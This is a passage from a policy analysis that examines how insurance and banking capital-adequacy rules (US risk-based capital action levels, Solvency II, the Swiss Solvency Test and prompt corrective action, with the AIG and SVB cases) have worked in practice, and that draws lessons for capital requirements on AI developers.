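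The newest evidence, the American Academy of Actuaries' *Update on RBC Ratios and Impairment Risk Research Initiative* (2026), covers 2011 to 2023 and counts an insurer as impaired mainly when a court places it in receivership. Across all insurers, the RBC ratio had almost no relationship with impairment. A clear relationship appeared when the analysis excluded the smallest tenth of companies and those with ratios above roughly 1,200% to 1,500%. Extreme ratios are common. The NAIC's table lists 438 companies above 10,000%, many of which may do almost no business.

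For property and casualty insurers in the narrower sample, the accompanying slides, *RBC Ratios and Impairment Risk* (2026), give these estimated probabilities of impairment:

| Capital ratio | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300% | 14% | 21% | 16% |
| 400% | 7% | 12% | 12% |
| 500% | 3% | 7% | 9% |
| 700% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 1,000% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

An insurer at 300% is above all four action levels and just high enough to avoid the trend test, yet its estimated risk for the next year is twice that of an insurer at 400%. The table is better evidence that risk falls as the ratio rises than of the exact risk at each ratio, because the researchers selected the sample partly for how well the ratio fitted the impairments in it and had not yet tested how sensitive the results were to their choices.

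In studies of recent years, a low ratio also looks like a false alarm if it led to a plan that kept the insurer from becoming impaired. The older studies avoided this problem because their accounts, from 1989 to 1992, predate the rule. No commissioner had yet acted on the ratio, and no insurer had a legal reason to improve it.

### Losses that reach the accounts late

Many insurers fail because they charge too little or set aside too little to cover claims. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Best Study Finds Insurers' Insolvency Causes* (2004), the rating firm A.M. Best examined 871 impaired property and casualty insurers over 34 years and identified the main cause for 562. Deficient reserves or inadequate pricing accounted for 37.2% of those. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Insurance Company Insolvencies* (2010) cites an earlier survey in which state examiners also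 most often blamed under-reserving for failures between 1969 and 1987.

The capital ratio is poor at detecting this kind of failure because insurers estimate their own reserves. Suppose the insurer from the previous section, with $140 million of capital and a ratio of 212%, has reserves of $400 million and an R4 charge of 20% of that, or $80 million. If the claims will cost $460 million, the insurer has only $80 million of capital. Its R4 charge should be $92 million, which would raise the authorized control level from $65.9 million to $70.2 million and make the true ratio 114%. At that ratio, the commissioner should already be examining the company and giving it orders, but the reported 212% alone doesn't even require a plan.

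Underestimating claims therefore improves both halves of the ratio, which may be one reason the reserve charge predicted failure so poorly. Cummins, Harrington and Klein warn that capital requirements by themselves do little or nothing to reveal overstated capital. An AI developer that estimated the risks of its own models could likewise reduce its required capital by making a low estimate. If the developer had to set aside money for expected claims, the low estimate would also increase its reported capital.

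### Losses outside the insurer: AIG in 2008

In September 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurance groups. A subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, had sold credit default swaps, contracts that protect the buyer if a debt goes bad, on securities backed largely by mortgages. As those securities lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, the buyers could demand more collateral than the group could raise. Financial Products was not an insurance company, so its swaps were not counted in any insurer's required capital.

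AIG's US life insurers also got into trouble through securities lending. They lent bonds to banks and brokers in return for cash, and the group invested much of the cash in mortgage-backed securities. When the borrowers returned the bonds and asked for their cash back, AIG couldn't sell those securities to repay them without a heavy loss. The parent put billions into the life insurers to restore their capital, and later in 2008 a vehicle financed mainly by the New York Fed bought mortgage securities from them for about $20 billion. State regulators maintained that AIG's insurance companies were solvent, and none of them went into receivership, but that outcome depended on money from a parent that the government was supporting.

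A simplified example shows how little warning the ratio gives of such losses. Suppose an insurer has capital of $3 billion and an authorized control level of $1 billion, so its ratio is 300%. After filing its annual report, it lends out $10 billion of bonds and invests the cash collateral in highly rated mortgage securities with a capital charge of 1%. The charge adds at most about $50 million to the authorized control level, so the ratio stays above 285%. If the insurer has to sell the securities at 80 cents on the dollar before its next annual report, it loses $2 billion and its ratio falls to about 100%.

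Sommer points out in *Empirical Evidence on the Value of Group-Level Financial Information* that regulators calculate the capital ratio and the FAST scores from the accounts of individual companies. They now also have a group capital calculation, which uses the risk-based capital requirements to assess whole insurance groups. A rule for AI developers would need a similar group-level calculation from the start, since a developer could easily train or operate a dangerous model in an affiliate.

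The NAIC is also still revising its charges for complex securities. A collateralized loan obligation divides the income from a pool of business loans into slices, and the lowest slice takes the first losses. A slice that covers losses between 10% and 12% of the pool is safe if losses reach 9% and worthless if they reach 12%, so its thickness matters as well as its rating. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2026) reported that in March 2026 actuaries presented possible new charges for life insurers, and a working group sought comments on a plan to collect data on slice thickness. At the working group's June meeting, its chair warned that this was the last opportunity to approve charges for that year, according to Forvis Mazars' *June 2026 NAIC Related Activity* (2026).

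### Affiliated reinsurers: PHL Variable

An insurer can also move liabilities to a reinsurer that it owns. Suppose the insurer with a ratio of 212% transfers policies with $500 million of liabilities to such a subsidiary, which holds $400 million of bonds and a $100 million guarantee. Standard accounting rules would not count the guarantee as an asset, but the subsidiary's regulator allows it, so on paper the subsidiary can cover its liabilities. If the guarantee proves worthless and the parent has to make up the difference, the parent's capital falls from $140 million to $40 million. Its ratio falls to 61%, which is low enough for a compulsory takeover.

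In May 2024, a court placed the Connecticut life insurer PHL Variable Insurance Company in rehabilitation, a form of receivership, along with two of its reinsurance subsidiaries, Concord Re and Palisado Re. The state's insurance commissioner had requested this. The authorities then limited what many policyholders could collect. PHL's liabilities already exceeded its assets, so it had none of the surplus that the lowest action level is meant to protect.

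In its revised preamble, the NAIC rules out special permissions to modify the capital formula. But most of the formula's inputs come from the insurer's accounts, and a state can permit a company to depart from the standard accounting rules. A regulator can therefore raise an insurer's capital ratio without changing the formula by letting the insurer count a doubtful asset. These accounting permissions are still a normal part of the system. In early 2026 the NAIC considered how states might use them to ease the transition to new rules on certain reinsurance contracts, and Forvis Mazars reports that 47 jurisdictions saw no need for further guidance or tools.

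One NAIC proposal would improve disclosure by making insurers label assets that they can't freely use because of certain reinsurance arrangements. Another would base the capital charge for a secured loan on its collateral, but it would not take effect before the end of 2027. Labels would help examiners identify restricted assets, but they would not stop a regulator from counting an asset that it should have rejected.

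### Legal authority to act

Cummins, Harrington and Klein also defend the action levels on grounds that do not depend on prediction. The levels give a commissioner legal authority to intervene and may force the commissioner to act when others are pressing for delay. Delay was a concern when the NAIC designed the system. In 1990 and 1991 a House subcommittee and Congress's auditors criticised state regulators for monitoring insurers too loosely and tolerating weak ones.

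This helps explain why regulators use both systems. FAST can be secret and change from year to year because they use it only to decide which companies to look at first. A commissioner could hardly seize a company because of a secret score. Even if FAST flagged an insurer a year earlier, the capital ratio is a better legal basis for a takeover because it comes from a published formula that the insurer can check. In the reserves example above, an examiner who found the missing $60 million could have the insurer's report corrected. The ratio would then drop from 212% to 114%, and the commissioner would gain the power to issue orders.

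The defence has limits. The authority does little good if nobody looks for the missing $60 million, and AIG's swaps would not have appeared in any of its insurers' ratios even after a careful examiner had corrected those ratios.

Harrington draws a different lesson from the weak predictions, which is that capital requirements should be low enough to affect few sound insurers. In a slightly simplified form of his model, *α* is the share of companies that would hold too little capital without a rule, *π*₁ is the chance of wrongly flagging a sound company and *π*₂ the chance of missing a weak one. Making a weak company hold more capital brings a benefit *b*, and making a sound one do so imposes a cost *c*. The net benefit per company is:

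*α*(1 − *π*₂)*b* − (1 − *α*)*π*₁*c*

Suppose the test catches half of the weak companies and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If 20 companies in 100 are weak, the rule is worth having if *b* is more than 0.8 times *c*. If only five are weak, *b* must be more than 3.8 times *c*. Harrington thinks insurers are closer to the second case, because customers, brokers and rating agencies already push most of them to hold plenty of capital. In 1999 the median property and casualty insurer had 327% of the capital required at the company action level, or a ratio of 654% by the measure used here.

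Most people whom an AI model might injure can't protect themselves by choosing a better-capitalised developer, so *α* is probably higher than for insurers, and preventing a catastrophe would make *b* very large. Both favour a strict rule for AI developers. But a new formula for AI risk would probably misclassify many companies, and a strict rule makes each mistake more damaging.

Capital rules can also change what companies do, which a test of prediction doesn't measure. Harrington wrote that nobody knew how far the US rules had raised capital or reduced risk-taking. More recently, the economist Shiming Wu used a 2017 policy change to estimate that each extra $1 million of required capital leads insurers to hold $3.34 million more and raise prices by 0.218 percentage points. In Wu's model, abolishing the requirements would increase the insolvency rate by 0.09 percentage points and cut prices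 by about 5.1%. The estimated effect on insolvency is small, but most of the insurers in the model already hold more than the minimum.

### Revising the formula for rare and new risks

The NAIC set up a task force in spring 2025 to review the whole framework, and *New NAIC task force urged to update RBC* (Hilton, 2025) describes calls for it to prevent more failures. Tail risk, the chance of rare but very large losses, soon became contentious. In InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC gets pushback on fast-track effort to add 'rigor'*, one participant argues that equal capital for equal risk has to include tail risk. The life insurers' trade association warned that changing the formula could make some products harder to get, especially long-term ones.

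The task force adopted its principles in December 2025 and planned to look for gaps in the formulas and publicize the framework's strengths during 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *December 2025 NAIC Related Activity* (2026). Under the NAIC principles, the formulas should now account for tail risk where appropriate. They should also be updated to cover emerging risks by the time these become material to the industry or to an identifiable group of companies.

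## European insurers: two capital requirements with deadlines

Unlike the US formula, Solvency II, the European Union's law on insurers' capital, sets a single safety target. An insurer must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the coming year. This amount, the solvency capital requirement (SCR), is a value at risk, meaning the loss that the insurer has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding within the year.

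The minimum capital requirement (MCR) is a lower amount, and an insurer that falls below it may lose its right to do business. Solvency II sets a deadline for restoring capital under each requirement. The US model act requires a plan from an insurer that falls below 200%, but it sets no deadline for restoring the capital.

### How insurers calculate the requirements

Most insurers calculate the SCR with a standard formula, which estimates how much they would lose in a series of shocks and then combines the losses. For example, *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), which amends Solvency II, sets the charge for certain shares at the loss from an immediate 22% fall in their value, or €22 million on €100 million of shares. To use this charge, an insurer must intend to hold the shares for more than five years on average and meet some other conditions. Like the US formula, the standard formula assumes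 that the worst losses won't all happen together. With the supervisor's approval, an insurer can replace some or all of the formula with its own internal model.

Insurers calculate the MCR more crudely, from a few figures in their accounts, such as premiums and reserves. A national version of the rule in the legal database Better Regulation sets the MCR at a level that should cover an insurer's losses over one year with 85% probability, or in all but the worst year in about seven. It describes the MCR as the amount below which policyholders would face "an unacceptable level of risk" if the company kept operating.

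The MCR normally has to lie between 25% and 45% of the SCR. EIOPA's *Minimum Capital Requirement*, from the EU's insurance and pensions authority, gives a formula equivalent to:

MCR = max{*A*, min[0.45 × SCR, max(0.25 × SCR, *L*)]}

Here *L* is the result of the simple calculation and *A* is a fixed minimum, which EIOPA lists as €4 million for a life insurer. If the SCR is €100 million, an *L* of €35 million gives an MCR of €35 million, an *L* of €15 million gives an MCR of €25 million, and an *L* of €60 million gives an MCR of €45 million. The US mandatory control level, at 35% of the formula's total, would be in the middle of this range.

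### What happens after a breach

An insurer must tell its supervisor as soon as it notices that it has fallen below either requirement, or that it might do so within three months. The next steps come from EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement* and EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Minimum Capital Requirement*, except for the rule on authorisation, which is in a separate article of the directive:

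| | Below the SCR | Below the MCR |
|---|---|---|
| Plan due | Recovery plan within 2 months | Short-term finance scheme within 1 month |
| Time to restore capital | 6 months, plus 3 if the supervisor agrees | 3 months |
| Limits on disposing of assets | In exceptional circumstances, if the supervisor expects things to get worse | At the supervisor's discretion |
| Loss of authorisation | Not automatic | Compulsory if the scheme is clearly inadequate or fails |

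These deadlines run from the day the insurer notices the breach. If it notices on January 15, 2026 that its capital is below the SCR, it must submit a plan by March 15 and restore its capital to the SCR by July 15, or by October 15 with the extension. Under the US model act, insurers report annually, so a regulator might not learn of a similar breach for over a year. The European deadlines still depend on the insurer checking its capital and reporting any shortfall.

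An insurer can comply by raising capital or by reducing its risks, for example by buying more reinsurance. *The Standard Formula* (2024), a guide by the law firm Skadden, explains that the recovery plan must cover the company's reinsurance policy, and that EIOPA wants specific actions with a timeline for each. An AI developer could also raise capital or reduce its risks. Withdrawing a dangerous model might be much quicker than raising $5 billion, but it would reduce the risk only if nobody else had a copy.

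The power to freeze assets also seems useful for AI. It could stop a developer from moving money to its owners or affiliates while victims prepare their claims, and a regulator could use it without understanding how the model works. Supervisors in other EU countries must impose the same limits if the home supervisor asks, which matters for a company with data centres in several countries. But a total freeze could be dangerous if it stopped the developer from paying the people who keep its models secure.

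An insurer that loses its authorisation can't sell new policies, but it still has to pay claims on the old ones. The amended directive therefore requires supervision to continue at least until winding-up proceedings begin. A regulator of AI developers would need a similar rule, since a company that has lost its licence might still have the weights of a dangerous model.

The amendments, which apply from January 30, 2027, also make the triggers earlier. Supervisors will be able to act when an insurer's solvency is deteriorating, even if it is still above the SCR. They can make it carry out a recovery plan prepared in advance, and suspend bonuses, dividends and share buybacks. The one-month deadline for a finance scheme will also start when the insurer sees a risk of falling below the MCR, even before a breach. If nobody has opened winding-up proceedings within two months of the insurer's warning,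 the supervisor must consider freezing its assets.

### More time when the whole market falls

A six-month deadline works well for one troubled insurer, but it could make matters worse if many insurers are short of capital at once. Suppose that after a stock market crash, fifty insurers each have €900 million of capital and an SCR of €1 billion. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each €100 of shares adds €40 to the SCR. An insurer that can't raise capital must sell €250 million of shares to bring its SCR down to €900 million. Together the fifty would sell €12.5 billion. If those sales push share prices down by another 2%, an insurer with €1 billion of shares left loses €20 million, its capital falls below its SCR again, and it has to sell more.

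To prevent this kind of forced selling, supervisors can extend the deadline for restoring the SCR by up to seven years. EIOPA must first declare an exceptional adverse situation, at the request of a national supervisor. It can do so only when a sharp and unforeseen market fall, persistently low interest rates or a high-impact catastrophe has seriously harmed insurers that make up a significant share of the market or of a line of business. Each insurer given an extension must report its progress every three months and loses the extension if it has made no significant progress. The extension does not apply to the MCR.

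The standard formula also adjusts the charge for shares, lowering it after prices have fallen and raising it after they have risen. Under the amended directive, the charge can move by up to 13 percentage points in either direction. In the example, a reduction from 40% to 27% on the original €1.25 billion of shares would cut each insurer's SCR by about €163 million and raise its ratio to about 107%, so none of the fifty would have to sell. According to a document published by the Council of the European Union, a 2021 evaluation found that Solvency II was broadly effective but that insurers' solvency positions were still too volatile in the short term.

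From 2027, supervisors can combine this leniency with restrictions. During a shock to the whole sector, they can stop especially vulnerable insurers from paying dividends and bonuses. If an insurer is running out of cash, they can, as a last resort, impose a three-month ban on its life insurance customers cashing in their policies, and renew it if necessary. The insurer can't pay dividends or bonuses while the ban lasts.

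AI developers could also run short of capital together. An accident at one company might reduce the value of the others, and a rush to sell would further lower the prices of chips and data centres. Extra time to raise money would be reasonable then. But if the ratio has fallen because the developer's own models have become more dangerous, seven years of leniency would defeat the rule's purpose. A law could extend the deadline only for the part of the shortfall that comes from falling asset prices.

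### The Swiss test and the size of the worst losses

Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own rule, the Swiss Solvency Test. It took effect in 2011, according to *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)*, a page from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. Like the EU rule, it looks one year ahead, but it uses the expected shortfall at 99%, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

For ordinary risks the two measures give nearly the same answer. If losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, the European requirement is 2.58 standard deviations and the Swiss one is 2.67. They can differ enormously for rare disasters. Suppose an AI developer faces only one possible loss in the coming year:

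| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Value at risk, 99.5% | Expected shortfall, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $10 billion | $0 | $4 billion |
| 0.4% | $100 billion | $0 | $40 billion |
| 0.6% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| 0.6% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $60 billion |

If the loss has a probability of 0.4%, it falls outside the 99.5% of outcomes that value at risk covers, so the developer needs no capital for it, however large it is. At 0.6%, the developer needs capital for the whole loss. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to argue for 0.4%, and nobody has the data to refute it. Expected shortfall rises only from $4 billion to $6 billion between the same two probabilities, so the developer would gain much less by arguing for the lower one.

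The disadvantage of expected shortfall is that it requires estimating how bad the worst cases are, as well as how likely. If the estimated loss is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the requirement. For some heavy-tailed losses, the average isn't finite. Expected shortfall still seems the better measure for AI, because a requirement that can leave out a $100 billion disaster is hard to defend.

### Swiss thresholds and early reports

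The *Aufsichtsverordnung*, Switzerland's supervision ordinance, published on LexFind, sorts insurers into three zones by capital ratio. An insurer is in the green zone above 100%, the yellow zone between 100% and 33%, and the red zone below 33%. An earlier FINMA circular also had an orange zone between 80% and 33%, in which insurers could not pay dividends, but the rules in force since January 2024 merge it with the yellow zone.

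An insurer in the yellow zone has two months to submit a plan that will very probably return it to green within 24 months of the plan's approval. Those 24 months are far longer than the six allowed under Solvency II, but in the meantime FINMA can use any of its protective powers that it considers necessary, including stopping new business and ordering the insurer to wind down existing policies. An insurer in the red zone must stop selling policies and wind down unless it can show FINMA that immediate measures will clearly get it out of the zone within a short time. FINMA can allow exceptions.

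The 80% threshold still applies to certain bonds that count as capital. Their contracts must provide that investors lose their claims or receive shares in exchange if the ratio falls below 80%. This removes a debt without negotiation but brings in no new cash. Investors in such bonds would have a good reason to watch an AI developer's risks, provided the ratio reflected those risks.

Swiss insurers also need FINMA's permission before they pay a dividend, cancel reinsurance or take any other step relevant to their solvency, if they would be outside the green zone immediately afterwards. The same rule for AI would require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model that would take its ratio below 100%. In the first section's example, where a more dangerous model reduced the ratio from 125% to 71%, the regulator would have to decide whether to allow the model before the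 risk existed.

An insurer must report a large fall in its ratio even if it is still in the green zone. FINMA's insurance ordinance (2024) sets the threshold at a relative fall of at least 20% since the last calculation, or at least 33% if the ratio was above 190%. A fall from 180% to 140% counts, because 40 is about 22% of 180. For AI developers, this rule would be much more useful than an annual figure.

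### Approving and correcting internal models

A Swiss insurer that wants to use its own model must prove that none of FINMA's standard models captures its risks well enough. The insurer can apply for approval only after FINMA has accepted this. In the application, it must explain the model's assumptions and weaknesses and compare the model's results with those of the current or a standard model. It must also include a validation report by competent people who are independent enough to criticise the model. Once FINMA has approved the model, the insurer must use its results in managing the business and get permission for changes that move the capital ratio by 5% or more.

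The ordinance allows expert judgment where statistical methods won't work, but the experts must be competent, and the insurer must document their reasoning and state how uncertain their estimates are. AI developers could meet these conditions. Comparing a model with experience would be harder. A model of AI catastrophes could pass every check of its documentation and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

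FINMA first reviews whether an application meets the requirements, and can examine the model in depth later. If the model is flawed, FINMA can let the insurer keep using it with adjustments or extra capital, or temporarily impose a different model, according to its circular on the Swiss test (FINMA, 2024).

EU supervisors can also raise an insurer's requirement through a capital add-on. The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) reserves add-ons for exceptional circumstances and requires the supervisor to state its reasons. The supervisor changes the assumptions that don't fit the insurer and recalculates the SCR. Under Better Regulation's *Article 279 Add-ons in relation to deviations from Solvency Capital Requirement assumptions* (2015), an increase of 10% or more normally counts as a significant deviation. If an insurer has €110 million of capital and the supervisor raises its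 SCR from €100 million to €115 million, its ratio falls from 110% to 96%, and it has two months to submit a recovery plan.

Supervisors can impose add-ons on users of the standard formula too, or require them to use an internal model if the formula doesn't suit their risks. Supervisors can also impose an add-on for serious weaknesses in governance. A regulator of AI developers could do the same to a company that ignores its own safety procedures.

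Insurers have a financial reason to prefer internal models that produce low capital requirements. A model is expensive to build, and an insurer whose model gave a higher figure than the standard formula could usually keep using the formula. Approved models therefore probably reduce requirements on average, although this is inferred from incentives, not measured. A low figure doesn't prove that a model is too lenient, since the standard formula may overstate that insurer's risks. The amended directive requires insurers with internal models to report an estimate under the standard formula every two years, or more often on request, so that supervisors can compare the two figures.

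Solvency II sets no general limit on how far a model's result can fall below the standard formula's. An error in the model can also lower the MCR. If an error halves an insurer's SCR from €100 million to €50 million, the upper limit on its MCR drops from €45 million to €22.5 million. If the simple calculation gives €35 million, the insurer's MCR would then be €22.5 million, so the error would delay both triggers. The lowest action level for an AI developer should therefore not depend on the developer's own model.

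The Swiss rules partly address risks that a model omits. FINMA prescribes scenarios, and insurers must add their own, including extreme events that combine several kinds of risk. If the model doesn't capture a scenario well enough, the insurer must account for it in its required capital. For an AI developer with no other large losses to cover, a scenario with a 0.2% annual chance of a $50 billion accident would add $10 billion to the expected shortfall. The developer would have to count the accident, though the regulator would still have to defend the 0.2% estimate.

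## US banks: prompt corrective action

Once a US bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, its regulator has 90 days to close it, with limited exceptions. Congress made this rule in 1991 as the last step of a system called prompt corrective action, which resembles the action levels states began to adopt for insurers two years later. More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and 2010, so this system has faced a much harder test than the insurers' version.

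### Why Congress limited regulators' discretion

Between 1980 and 1994, 1,617 banks and 1,295 savings and loan institutions, which mainly made home loans, closed or needed financial assistance. The cost was $197.6 billion, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), a report by the inspectors general of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC insures deposits, now generally up to $250,000, and manages the closure of failed banks. Many analysts partly blame regulatory forbearance, the practice of letting a troubled bank stay open in the hope that it will recover.

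Forbearance is expensive because insured depositors have little reason to leave a failing bank, and its owners have little left to lose. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and owes its depositors $102 million. Closing it would cost the insurance fund $2 million and leave the owners with nothing. If the bank stays open and makes a bet that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $20 million, the owners have a 50% chance of ending up with $8 million. The fund has a 50% chance of losing $22 million, so its expected loss rises from $2 million to $11 million.

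The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1991 that regulators preferred to work with bankers and persuade them, but got better results when they took the most forceful action available. The Treasury concluded that year that it was difficult, if not impossible, to tell whether regulators had delayed improperly. This is an argument for a fixed rule, since nobody can hold a regulator to account for a delay that might have been reasonable.

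The Treasury proposed sorting banks into zones by capital. GAO wanted a series of "tripwires", the first set off by unsafe practices at banks that still looked healthy. Regulators objected that they couldn't quantify factors such as management quality and needed to consider each bank's circumstances. Congress chose capital as the main trigger because it considered capital an objective measure. It also told regulators to write standards for other aspects of a bank's business, but those standards have had much less effect.

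### The five categories

These thresholds applied from 1992 until after the financial crisis:

| Category | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 capital ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
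| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, excluding intangible assets such as goodwill. Total capital adds limited amounts of other items, such as some long-term debts that the bank repays only after paying its other creditors. The first two ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, which give safe assets less weight than risky ones, while the leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by average total assets. In 2015 regulators raised the Tier 1 thresholds and added a separate ratio for common equity.

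A bank has to pass every test. Suppose it has $1 billion of assets, $500 million of risk-weighted assets, $45 million of total capital and $35 million of Tier 1 capital. It passes the two risk-based tests, with total capital at 9% of risk-weighted assets and Tier 1 capital at 7%, but its leverage ratio is only 3.5%, so it is undercapitalised. The leverage ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how risky the assets are. A similar backstop for AI developers could require a minimum amount of capital for each dollar spent on computing power, whatever the developer's risk model shows.

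The restrictions add up as a bank moves down the categories:

| Category | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | None | None |
| Adequately capitalised | No new deposits through brokers without an FDIC waiver | None |
| Undercapitalised | Plan to restore capital; no dividends or management fees; limits on growth; approval for acquisitions, new branches and new activities; no brokered deposits | Order the bank to raise capital, cut risky activities, limit deposit interest rates, replace managers or sell businesses |
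| Significantly undercapitalised | Limits on officers' pay; at least one of the optional steps above | Receivership if the bank doesn't submit or carry out a plan, or doesn't raise capital when ordered to |
| Critically undercapitalised | Receivership or conservatorship (another form of official control) within 90 days; no payments on subordinated debt | Extension of the deadline |

Most of the mandatory restrictions take effect automatically, so a regulator can't delay them by doing nothing. To extend the 90-day deadline, the regulator and the FDIC must agree and explain in writing why waiting would serve the law's purpose. After 270 days, they must appoint a receiver or conservator unless they certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail. Banks report quarterly, so the regulator learns of a shortfall sooner than an insurance commissioner who relies on an annual report.

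### What happened after 2007

Bank failures fell in the early years of prompt corrective action, from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. The Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, gave the rule some of the credit. FDIC officials say that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. But the economy was growing for most of this period, so these figures don't show how much of the decline was due to the rule.

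In 1996, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that the thresholds would probably trigger action only after examiners knew about a bank's problems. Other early research found that the new thresholds would have missed most of the banks that were in serious danger of failing between 1984 and 1989.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined what happened in the crisis. From January 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. By the end of that period, their status was as follows:

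| Outcome | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved, often through a merger, at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and no longer in trouble | 30 |

Another 25 banks failed without ever being recorded as undercapitalised. Of the 270 that were recorded, only 162 started at the undercapitalised level. The other 108 were first recorded as significantly undercapitalised (69) or critically undercapitalised (39), so regulators had no chance to try the earlier steps on them. Nearly half of the 270 spent two quarters or less below the thresholds before failing.

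All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without going through the system. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that going through the system reduced losses by one to three percentage points of assets, but this difference could be due to chance. The fund's balance fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009. GAO put the total cost of failures at almost $60 billion, while the inspectors general later cited an FDIC estimate of $82.4 billion for a slightly different set of banks.

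Regulators largely followed the 90-day rule, so ignoring it did not cause these losses. According to the inspectors general, 117 banks became critically undercapitalised between January 2006 and March 2010, of which regulators closed 105 within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. This is strong evidence that a clear legal duty can overcome forbearance. Federal regulators told the inspectors general that the rule helped because state regulators and bank officials could easily understand it.

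However, the banks' assets were worth far less than their accounts showed. One quarter before failure, the median bank still reported equity of 1.76% of its assets, whereas banks that failed in 1980–1994 had a median of minus 1.03%. But when independent advisers valued the assets of 190 failed banks for immediate sale, the median discount was 36%. If a bank with $1 billion of assets and $20 million of equity were closed at the 2% threshold, a 36% discount would leave its assets $340 million short of its liabilities.

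Losses across all failed institutions averaged 25.0% of assets in 2006–2010, up from 20.6% in 1980–1994, although the FDIC cautioned that the later figure was a preliminary estimate. Many economists had expected the 1991 law to reduce loss rates dramatically. The law required regulators to act promptly once a bank's capital ratio fell, but the ratio fell too late, and a rule triggered by a measure cannot take effect before that measure changes.

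Part of the delay came from the banks' own estimates. Of the 314 undercapitalised banks that the FDIC supervised, 69 had to amend their reports, often because examiners found they had set aside too little for bad loans. Insurers that underestimate their claims overstate their capital ratios in the same way.

Premiums were also a weak indicator of coming failures. The deposit insurance fund lost $36.1 billion on the ten costliest failures, but those banks had paid only $243.5 million in premiums for 2004 onward. The FDIC made the industry prepay three years of premiums, about $45 billion, to keep cash in the fund. AI developers do not pay into a comparable fund.

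### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. At the end of 2022 it had $209 billion of assets and $175 billion of deposits, and its parent company reported common equity of 12% of risk-weighted assets. That ratio was above the average for banks of similar size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). California's regulator closed the bank on March 10, 2023.

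SVB had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rise, such bonds lose value even if the borrower is certain to repay. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 per $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4%. Accounting rules let a bank record a bond at cost if it plans to hold the bond until it matures, so the loss doesn't reduce the bank's reported capital.

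At the end of 2022, SVB's parent had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds of this kind, and equity of about $16 billion. If the ratios had counted the losses in full, the bank would have been close to the lowest threshold or below it. *Additional Topics*, part of the Federal Reserve's account of the failure, describes an internal Federal Reserve report from June 2022 that listed SVB's parent among the banks with the highest unrealised losses relative to capital.

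Leaving out these losses makes sense if depositors stay until the bonds mature. But most of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss and needed new capital. The next day depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, almost a quarter of the deposits it had held at the end of 2022.

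No trigger could have worked in that time, because the last reported ratios were healthy and the next quarterly report was weeks away. The ratios also didn't measure whether the bank could pay its depositors on a given day. SVB lasted two days after its announcement, while even a bank that had just become critically undercapitalised would have had up to 90 days. The FDIC first estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $20 billion, and PYMNTS's *SVB's Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed's Watchdog Wants to Know Why* gives a later estimate of $16.1 billion.

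Examiners raised concerns about how SVB managed its risks and its access to cash as early as 2018, and in 2021 they found "foundational shortcomings" in its planning for a cash shortage. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, had left some of the FDIC's liquidity recommendations unresolved since 2018. The FDIC took enforcement action against Signature the day before it closed.

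An AI developer's accounts could similarly hide losses. Chips bought for $10 billion may still be on the books at $7 billion even if a forced sale would bring in only $3 billion.

### Triggers other than capital

GAO has argued since 1991 that regulators should also have to act on signs of trouble other than low capital. For its 2011 review, it tested measures that researchers had identified in the 1990s, along with a new index of how heavily a bank's loans were concentrated in a few sectors. In its model, the average bank had about a 2.8% chance of failing within a year. That chance rose to 7.8% when bad loans increased by one standard deviation, and to 3.7% when concentration increased by the same amount. It fell to 2.3% with a similar increase in holdings of securities, which a bank can sell quickly.

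The model was especially useful for the banks that bypassed the capital triggers. Using figures from early 2008, it put their average failure risk at about 20%, compared with 3% for healthy banks. Banks that later failed also had more bad loans as early as the first quarter of 2007, when these made up 1.29% of their assets, compared with 0.64% at similar healthy banks. A year later the figures were 4.54% and 1.25%.

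These measures would probably not have caught SVB, though. Its problem was bonds rather than bad loans, and the model treated a large holding of securities as a sign of safety. The model measured unstable funding by large certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term savings, but SVB depended on business customers who could withdraw their money at any time. FDIC officials made the general point to GAO that the factors behind past crises may not matter in the next one.

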